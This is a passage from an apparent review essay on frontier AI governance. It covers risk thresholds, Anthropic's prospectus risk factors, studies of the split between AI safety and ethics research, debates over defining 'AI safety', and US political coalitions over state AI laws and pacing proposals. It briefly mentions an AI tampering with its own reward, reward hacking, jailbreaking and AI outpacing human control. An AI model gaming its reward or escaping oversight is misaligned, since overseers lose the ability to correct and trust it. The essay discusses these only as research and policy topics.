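But the steps may not be independent. An attacker who gets good help from a model with the design might also get good help with the rest. If success at the first step raises the chance of each later step to 50%, the result is:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1 in 80

The second estimate is 125 times the first, although the first step is no easier.

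Touzet and colleagues compared safety practices in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For instance, an engineer may have to show that no single failure can kill anyone. Engineers can do this when people have designed a machine part by part and know what each part does. AI developers train their models on data and cannot fully explain the result, so they can't offer a comparable guarantee. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

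*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that the new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management, and may even undermine it. This is partly because most standards for managing AI risk assume a system with a narrow purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

Ziosi and colleagues take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000, which is about an organisation's objectives, but prefer ISO/IEC Guide 51 for the content because it deals with harm to people. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to deal with a risk by sharing it, for example with an insurer, or by knowingly accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues leave out both options because neither reduces harm. If an AI developer insured itself against causing a plague, the policy might cover the cost of a lawsuit, but it would not protect anybody from the disease.

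A developer also decides for itself how much danger other people should tolerate. Anthropic's August risk report lists two changed thresholds, one for novel weapons and one for AI that automates AI research. Better knowledge may justify such changes, but a company with a new model to sell has a financial interest in where the thresholds are set. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. Policymakers would choose those limits, since no calculation can show how much risk a society should accept.

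### The case for the developers' approach

Developers can reply that accident data is available only after accidents have happened. Testing a model's abilities measures risk imperfectly, but a company can do it before anyone is hurt. Developers also know their models better than outsiders do, and publishing every detail of a weapons-related test could help an attacker.

AI developers can revise their own policies quickly. Anthropic describes its policy as its view of what best practice should be as AI changes, even where that goes beyond the law. The company issued five new versions between February and July 2026, while the EU's computing threshold stayed the same. But quick revision can weaken a policy, as it did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

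These are good reasons for developers to do much of the testing, but weaker reasons for letting them decide which results are acceptable. Anthropic partly concedes this in its proposal for a government agency.

### Catastrophe in a share prospectus

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public has to tell investors what could go wrong. In the September 2026 Semafor column *How do you price the end of the world?*, journalists wondered how lawyers for AI companies would handle extinction in these disclosures. They drafted their own warning that there was "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

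Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged this concern "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

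The table pairs some events in the prospectus with the losses Anthropic described. It uses passages quoted by Ortutay, Nolan and the blogger P.M. Carpenter (*Anthropic’s IPO statement*, 2026).

| Possible event | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than safety measures | Safety incidents, government intervention, a damaged reputation and harm to the business |
| Any developer's model causes a serious incident | Public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry |
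| A flaw passes from one model to its successors | Less ability to deploy advanced and useful models |
| A catastrophic incident causes enormous damage | Insurers may be unable to cover it |
| The company cannot get enough computing power | Models that cannot compete with those of its rivals |

Companies have to explain in their risk factors what might hurt an investment, so catastrophe and a shortage of computing power appear in the same list. Banks do much the same when they record discrimination as a possible fine. In the second row, the disaster might come from another company's model, and Anthropic's loss would come from the regulation that follows.

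Commentators disagreed about how frank the warnings were. Mills called the filing "unusually candid" and counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz complained that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic presents most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound like a normal company. The word count is weak evidence against his complaint, since the same section covers staff turnover, opposition to data centres and a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

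Anthropic also warned investors about moving too slowly. Mills reports that it told them its success depends largely on building the best models, but that the models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, it also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Shareholders could lose at most the price of their shares in either case, even though losing control of AI would be incomparably worse for humanity than Anthropic losing to a competitor. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

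Outside the risk factors, the prospectus does recognise other people's losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

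## Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Safety and ethics researchers study many of the same problems, but they seldom write papers together. Between 2018 and 2020, Baum, Prunkl, Whittlestone and others looked for common ground between the two groups. More recent researchers have measured how separate the groups are and argued about whether a broader meaning of "AI safety" would bring them closer.

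### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

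Papers that matched only safety terms counted as safety, those that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. Just under 10% were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between safety and ethics. Authors were labelled in the same way, based on their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. In 83.1% of these links, both authors belonged to the same community. If people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

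They also counted how many links separate one researcher from another. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller then shuffled the labels among the researchers and measured again to see which results any network of this shape would produce.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
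| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The link between the communities looks fragile because it depends heavily on the best-connected 1% of authors, only about 46 people. The shuffled network depends on them almost as heavily, which suggests that they simply collaborate a lot and don't specialize in bringing the two sides together. The abstract and the published *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) both attribute the bridging to 5% of "papers", although the results concern authors.

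The distances are also less uneven than the word "divide" suggests. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers are connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from their own. Much of the measured gap comes from how closely safety researchers work with one another.

### What the 83% leaves out

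Just over half of the 4,564 authors are mixed, meaning they have written both safety and ethics papers. That is hard to reconcile with two closed communities. Any collaboration between the two fields must include at least one mixed author, because a joint paper by someone who had written only safety papers and someone who had written only ethics papers would make at least one of them mixed.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but they seem to have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other. They report 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which combine to exactly 83.1% if everyone belongs to one of two groups. If so, a person who works on both subjects would count as a member of one community, and their work with that community would count as evidence of separation.

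The method also raises the figure because co-authors share the label of their joint papers, so two students who have only written papers together will always match. Shuffling the authors' labels does not correct for this.

The study's idea of safety is much broader than the prevention of catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller told the language model that a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content was a typical safety paper. They left out preprints, journals and forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. The 83.1% therefore mostly describes two kinds of conference research, and is weaker evidence about the people who argued over the pause letter in 2023. Roytburg and Miller also didn't compare safety and ethics with any other pair of neighbouring fields, so it's unclear whether this much separation is unusual. They acknowledge that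 people who never write together may still read and use each other's work.

### Four ways to deal with the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the two sides deal with each other:

- **Radical confrontation.** People try to discredit the other side. Careful criticism can expose hidden assumptions, but personal attacks drive away newcomers and anyone with mixed views.
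- **Disengagement.** People avoid the disagreement, often by saying that they would rather concentrate on technical work. This keeps the peace but leaves caricatures of each side unchallenged.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence.** The groups share a conference or a committee but divide the work, with one side handling fairness and the other alignment. Problems that need both can then go unnoticed.
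- **Critical bridging.** People state their disagreements openly and work together on particular problems where they can.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was founded to unite safety and ethics researchers, but Roytburg and Miller observe that its call for papers still tended to put the two concerns in separate tracks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging" between safety and ethics researchers, specifically through work on shared problems. They do not try to reconcile the groups' moral and political views, which they think would require sociological and anthropological research. They accept that confrontation may sometimes be better, because compromise can weaken demands that ought to stay strong.

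### The same problems from different directions

They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers to find problems the two fields share. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and other organisations. They assigned each paper to a community by its source rather than its wording.

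One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk, once using a list made for the paper's own field and once using both fields' lists combined. A paper from one field that fitted a category from the other field's list was a sign of overlap. This overlap stood out on seven problems.

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
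|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Can the people affected understand a decision and challenge it? | Can developers understand, monitor and control the model? |
| Badly specified systems | Do people and the system misunderstand each other in use? | Did the designers give it the wrong requirements? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests measure fairness properly? | Do the tests reveal misuse and dangerous abilities? |
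| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Did the developer use private, copyrighted or abusive material? | What has the model memorised, and how well does it generalise? |
| Conditions that differ from the training data | Does the system remain fair? | Does it still perform well? |
| Malicious use | How can developers prevent jailbreaking, data poisoning and unethical commands? | How can they prevent jailbreaking and data poisoning? |

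These questions can be close. Suppose the lender trained its credit model during an economic boom and still uses it in a recession. A safety researcher might measure how much less accurate the model has become, while an ethics researcher might check whether the extra errors fall mainly on one ethnic group. Both could use the same data and much of the same code.

Safety and ethics researchers differ in their methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design or evaluation, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of language models for signs of trouble, a method that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers they reviewed. Ethics researchers try to explain models mainly so that someone can be held accountable after a failure, while safety researchers do it to prevent failures.

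Safety and ethics papers have also become more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the two fields' papers had grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers had come to resemble ethics papers. They caution that some of the recent change may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write.

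These results don't conflict with Roytburg and Miller's, since two groups can study the same problem without working together. But broad categories make agreement look greater than it is. "Weak governance" could cover one paper that proposes banning a technology and another that proposes licensing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside disputes in which one side can gain only if the other loses, such as some over money. They show that researchers have plenty to collaborate on, but not that those researchers would agree on what to do first.

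### Has "safety" come to mean too much?

A broader definition of "AI safety" might make collaboration easier, or it might only hide the disagreement. Fearnley and Habli argue that the word "safety" has spread well beyond its meaning in engineering, and they borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against someone less powerful. The word later came to include behaviour in new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, including acts that were neither repeated nor intentional.

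Fearnley and Habli think "safety" has expanded to cover both new kinds of harm, such as injustice and extinction, and less severe ones, such as harm to mental wellbeing. Extinction is an odd example of a new kind of harm, because death was always the central concern of safety engineers. They reply that existential risk also includes a future in which people survive but lose control over their lives. Extinction may have been a late addition to "safety" in general, but Krueger's history of "AI safety" describes how many of the people who popularised that term had extinction in mind from the start.

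They see two main benefits in the wider meaning. Risk managers have to consider more kinds of harm and how these might interact. And since "safe" no longer has an obvious meaning, a developer who writes a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

Broadening the meaning of "safety" creates conflict, overload and vagueness. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the American workplace-safety regulator to also prevent discrimination and deal with layoffs. Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the expansion is good overall, but they want people to say which meaning they are using.

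### The case against tying safety to extinction

Other researchers think defining the term too narrowly is the more serious mistake. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give three reasons not to define AI safety by existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who want safe systems for other reasons. It could also mislead the public about what the field does, and it may lead people who doubt that AI will cause extinction to resist safety measures in general.

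To show how varied the field already was, they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work and checked the references of 11 influential papers. They ended the search on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. From 2,666 database results and 117 others, they kept 383 papers whose stated motives included a need for safe AI. They sorted these into eight groups. The largest dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that leads a model to misclassify pictures. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", such as an AI tampering with its own reward, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

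The review shows that many researchers pursue safety for reasons unrelated to extinction. But the search terms partly determined this result. The researchers searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that cope with bad data. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where existential risk is discussed more often. The three drawbacks are plausible predictions, but the review did not test them.

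The search terms did not include "fair" or "bias" either, so the review better supports uniting people who fear extinction with engineers who build reliable systems than with researchers who study discrimination.

### A definition that covers every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want the field to explicitly include discrimination. They define a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. Research on biased loan decisions and research on engineered plagues would both qualify.

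They compare this definition with two narrower ones, one that limits AI safety to future catastrophes and another that limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They ask which definition best explains why existing safety research belongs together and which would do most to reduce harm.

They point out that most technical research uses current models and isn't tied to any particular danger. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data, so a researcher who learns to remove one may learn something about removing the other. Limiting the field to engineering would be too narrow, because it would exclude philosophical work on whether advanced AI would seek power.

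They argue that a field should choose the projects that prevent the most harm, and that if it automatically favours work on catastrophes, it will pass over better projects and ignore useful experts. They therefore want research on catastrophic and other harms to appear at the same conferences. They also want funders to accept proposals that never mention catastrophe, and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

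Even this definition leaves out part of what fairness researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work that mainly aims at something other than reducing harm, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power or obtaining justice for people AI has already harmed. Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation seldom compensates anyone would therefore fall largely outside AI safety, however broad the definition of harm.

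### Would a broad term hide the worst outcomes?

People who prefer a narrow term fear that research on catastrophe would be crowded out of a broader field. A company could make its chatbot less rude, announce that its model was safer, and do nothing about biological weapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the same criticism of the narrow term, which they think lets companies talk about future catastrophes while resisting rules for current products. Companies could misuse either definition, so the potential for misuse isn't a reason to prefer one over the other.

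Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the main worry about a broad field by arguing that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. The field would still put that work first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't.

This reply works only if people can agree on how much harm a project prevents. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two hypothetical projects. One would prevent 300 creditworthy applicants from being wrongly refused credit, and an auditor could confirm the result. The other would reduce a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction by 1%, which would save 8,000 lives on average, but nobody could confirm it. Two funders could sincerely say they were choosing on merit and still disagree. One who relies on expected deaths would choose the extinction project, while one who wants evidence from deployed systems would choose the credit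 project.

Researchers in a separate field rarely have to defend their priorities to outsiders. This protects research whose benefits nobody can yet measure, but it can also protect bad research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare narrow fields with a broad one that chooses its projects well, which would naturally prevent more harm. They give less reason to expect that a real broad field, with competing researchers and limited money, would choose well.

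A practical compromise would be to use "AI safety" broadly and name the particular danger whenever money or a decision depends on it, which is close to what Fearnley and Habli recommend. Funders would then know what a proposal was about, though they would still have to decide which danger deserves more money.

### Can smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote both literature reviews, has also tried to connect the dangers that the two groups study. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about AI were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh argues that this contrast leaves out one way a catastrophe could happen.

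A "decisive" existential risk is the possibility of one sudden catastrophe, such as the badly programmed superintelligence on Bostrom's list. An "accumulative" existential risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that each weaken institutions people depend on, until a shock society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. AI-generated propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

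One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

The theory is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh describes a possible path to catastrophe but has not shown that the world is on it. She does not say how much disruption would be too much, and she leaves computer simulations of the process to future research. She sees no inherent reason to think an accumulative catastrophe is less plausible than a decisive one, but does not estimate the probability of either.

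Under the theory, someone who studies propaganda, surveillance or mass unemployment can reasonably say their work may also reduce existential risk. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. Discriminatory profiling is part of the background to her story, but no step in the collapse clearly depends on it. A lender that wrongly refuses 2,000 people because of their ethnicity does them serious harm, but it is hard to see how this would help bring down civilisation.

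Fairness researchers may also dislike the theory's reason for caring about such people. If discrimination matters because it could contribute to a collapse, the harm to its victims counts only as a possible cause of some larger loss. A company does much the same when it lists discrimination in its risk register because it could be fined. Kasirzadeh does not claim that social harms matter only for this reason, but the theory includes no other reason to prioritise them.

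Both groups could support her policy proposal without settling that question. She wants central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, and separate bodies that monitor AI's effects in particular sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for systemic risk. If those bodies recorded wrongful loan refusals, fairness researchers could use the data to help the applicants, whether or not the refusals contributed to a collapse.

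## Which political alliances and disputes followed?

Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but organisations from both sides have often signed the same political letters. A vague term, such as "AI risk" or "safety", may let people sign without noticing that they mean different things. Or they may know they disagree but have the same opponent, or want the same thing from lawmakers. The first explanation does not fit letters in which the signers openly list their different worries. If an alliance breaks up when the proposal changes, shared support for the original proposal probably held it together.

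### The campaigns over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill about mass casualties and other "critical harm", had some surprising supporters. Its sponsors listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, along with the Service Employees International Union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation.

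The actors' support for SB 1047 is the hardest to explain. AI had mainly hurt performers through fake pornography and the threat of digital copies that could take their jobs, and the bill addressed neither. According to Government Technology, J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda and leaders of SAG-AFTRA signed a letter to Governor Newsom about "grave threats" that "used to be the stuff of science fiction". They complained that the bill's "billionaire opponents" dismissed these threats as fantastical.

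A shared opponent explains this alliance better than a vague term does. Performers were already fighting technology companies over their voices and faces, and the letter was plainly about catastrophe. But the campaign's own website left room for supporters to want the bill for different reasons. On *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, organisers suggested that people explain why they "believe risks are real", without specifying which risks, or write about anything else they felt was important.

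The bill's opponents were also a mixed group. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) describes its signatories as coming from "across the ideological spectrum" and objects to the bill's regulation of model development. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists business and technology groups such as NetChoice and TechFreedom, and mentions that Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed the bill. These opponents could all support a veto without agreeing on how dangerous AI was.

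SB 53, California's next bill on catastrophic AI risk, attracted groups that work with children and young people, although it was not about children's use of apps. In a joint letter of September 2025, the youth-led advocacy group Encode AI (2025) and its partners argued that the bill would provide "the basic protections that we failed to enact" for social media. The comparison gave child-safety groups a reason to support the bill, since they had seen lawmakers wait too long to act on social media.

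### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a budget bill. The ban would have blocked Colorado's law on AI discrimination and any future California law on catastrophic AI risk.

Well over 100 organisations objected in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders. They included DAIR (the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru), the Center for Responsible Lending, the SEIU and Encode AI. The signatories warned of abuses ranging from "decisions on rental prices" to "the production of biological weapons". They acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill.

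This is strong evidence for the second explanation. The signatories described very different harms but asked only for the removal of a single section. They gave some harms more space than others. All their documented cases concerned existing systems, such as chatbots that had sexual conversations with children and software that made biased decisions about health care. Biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure came last, as things that could happen.

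Common Sense Media (2025), which advocates for children, joined Encode AI and two other groups in leading 77 organisations, which warned in a letter that the ban would block laws on sexualised AI companions, recommendation algorithms and whistleblower protection. The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, also sent the Senate a letter with more than 50 signatures. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) names the NAACP, Color Of Change and Public Citizen among the signatories. As the title of the Senate Commerce Committee's page *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* suggests, groups opposed the ban for different reasons.

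By June 30 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, was appealing to the Senate alongside the NAACP and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Their joint text was about children, artists and consumers, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute did not need to mention these risks, because removing the ban would also protect laws on catastrophic risks.

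Congress dropped the ban before President Trump signed the budget bill in July. His administration reportedly considered a similar measure for its AI Action Plan. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter to Trump, said there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". In November, some members of Congress tried to attach a ban to a defence spending bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) reports that more than 250 organisations opposed it, including SAG-AFTRA, Mozilla and Friends of the Earth. They repeated the May letter's sentence about rents and biological weapons word for word.

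### When the override became narrower

Nearly everyone who wants a state AI law has reason to oppose a ban on almost all of them. In 2026, lawmakers and companies proposed narrower bans. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

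In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but explicitly spare child-safety laws. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The court would consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available, and said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

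The critics Hashim quotes are mostly people who work on AI safety and governance. This is what we would expect if the second explanation is right, because a child-safety group has less reason to fight an override that spares its laws than it had to fight the 2025 override. The groups might still help each other out of loyalty, or because they expect to need help later. But a legislator could divide the 2025 alliance by exempting some members' laws.

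Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a longer defence quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic eventually wanted in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for, and that starting with a weak request was a bad sign even if Anthropic would welcome more.

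### Did opponents push the two sides together?

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a history of the field's names, the safety researcher David Krueger imagines future historians struggling with this period. He jokes that ethics advocates mistake safety advocates for accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, while accelerationists mistake safety advocates for ethics advocates, and safety advocates want to be friends with both groups.

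The second confusion has been useful to opponents of regulation. Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology companies used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had made reducing racial and gender bias a major goal. They could then encourage voters who disliked chatbots' views on race to distrust research on biological weapons as well.

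Opponents insulted ethics and safety advocates together, and as early as 2023 some safety advocates proposed an alliance for this reason. They argued that both groups faced the same few companies, and that technology enthusiasts would beat them both if they kept fighting each other. But the two groups did not become allies. Opponents' language also gave safety advocates a reason to keep their distance from ethics, and some did so by switching to the term "AI security".

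The proposed ban on state laws had a stronger effect. It would have applied to rules against biased hiring as well as rules against engineered plagues, and DAIR and Encode AI responded by signing the same letter. This was two years after Gebru accused the Future of Life Institute of fearmongering. Nothing in the letter suggests that either side had changed its mind about extinction.

### Naming extinction or "current issues"

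People who fear human extinction from AI can either warn politicians about it directly or campaign on children's safety and fraud, in the hope that the resulting laws will also help prevent catastrophe.

The campaign group ControlAI chose to talk to politicians directly about extinction and superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan, recalls in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that policy experts advised against this. They warned that politicians could not take these subjects seriously, and some recommended talking about "current issues" instead. Alfour thought the real obstacle was that most politicians had never heard the argument. ControlAI sent them cold emails, asked for meetings and explained it. In little more than a year, he reports, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

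If these figures are right, the experts were wrong to think that no politician would listen. The figures are weaker evidence that the briefings were persuasive, because lawmakers who answer a cold email about superintelligence may already be worried about it. Alfour is also describing his own organisation's success, and he has no comparison with similar lawmakers who heard only about current issues. In addition, 112 is under a tenth of the members of the two Houses of Parliament, and a politician risks much less by supporting a campaign than by voting for a law that an industry opposes.

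The better approach probably depends on the goal. To stop the ban on state laws, campaigners needed as many allies as possible, and most of those allies cared about harms they could already see. ControlAI wants binding rules on superintelligence, but a lawmaker who had heard only about unfair credit scores might support a law on credit scoring and consider the problem solved.

The Future of Life Institute used both approaches in the same year. In October 2025, a few months after it signed the appeal about children and artists, it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. A short introduction listed worries including economic obsolescence, lost civil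 liberties and extinction.

Those signatories also had different reasons for supporting the prohibition, and no obvious common opponent apart from the companies trying to build superintelligence. The proposal defined what should stop much more clearly than what would count as safe enough to start again, so the alliance might split over when to lift the prohibition.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, AI company staff made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171.

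They asked for the ability to slow down and did not say anyone should use it yet. They warned of a "real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it, but did not mention extinction. They explained that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

Signatories could add personal comments, which makes their reasons easier to compare. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thought people had to slow it down "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances about governance, safety and whether the technology would serve the public interest. Her 2021 paper on the risks of language models had left out superintelligence. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, called an American-backed effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world and everyone's prosperity.

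These people used "risk" and "existential" in different ways, but the request was specific enough that they did not have to agree on what either word meant. It was also modest enough that someone who wanted an immediate pause could sign it as a first step, and someone who doubted a pause would ever be necessary could sign it as a precaution. The two would disagree as soon as the tools existed and somebody proposed using them.

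### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed the employees' letter. That September he called for slower development, and the largest laboratories soon signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported the reaction of David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. Sacks thought the laboratories were free to slow down on their own initiative, and he wanted product liability to discipline them rather than a system of government approvals.

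Liability also appeals to many people who worry about present harms, because it can compensate victims. It works less well for catastrophes. A lender can compensate a rejected applicant, but no company could cover the damage from an engineered plague, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

On November 30, in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

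- companies would have to assess their models' risks
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators would work inside the laboratories
- "speed limits" would prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control
- government and industry would govern the pace of the whole frontier

In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

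Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but a small company cannot. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

But legislators can exempt small companies from most duties, as California did in SB 53. Sacks was also worried about the many small, customised models that businesses use, and a law limited to frontier developers would not cover most of those. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and an exemption could leave these out.

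Sacks and Amodei also disagree about the size of the danger. Sacks told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Even inexpensive rules would be wasteful if he is right, but they might be worth having if Amodei is right, despite the advantage they would give Anthropic over its competitors.

Some people who wanted more regulation also distrusted Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's November proposals, under which Congress would make the rules compulsory, partly answer this objection. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the proposals'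 reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". They may do better after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to remain an obstacle.

### The statement against Anthropic

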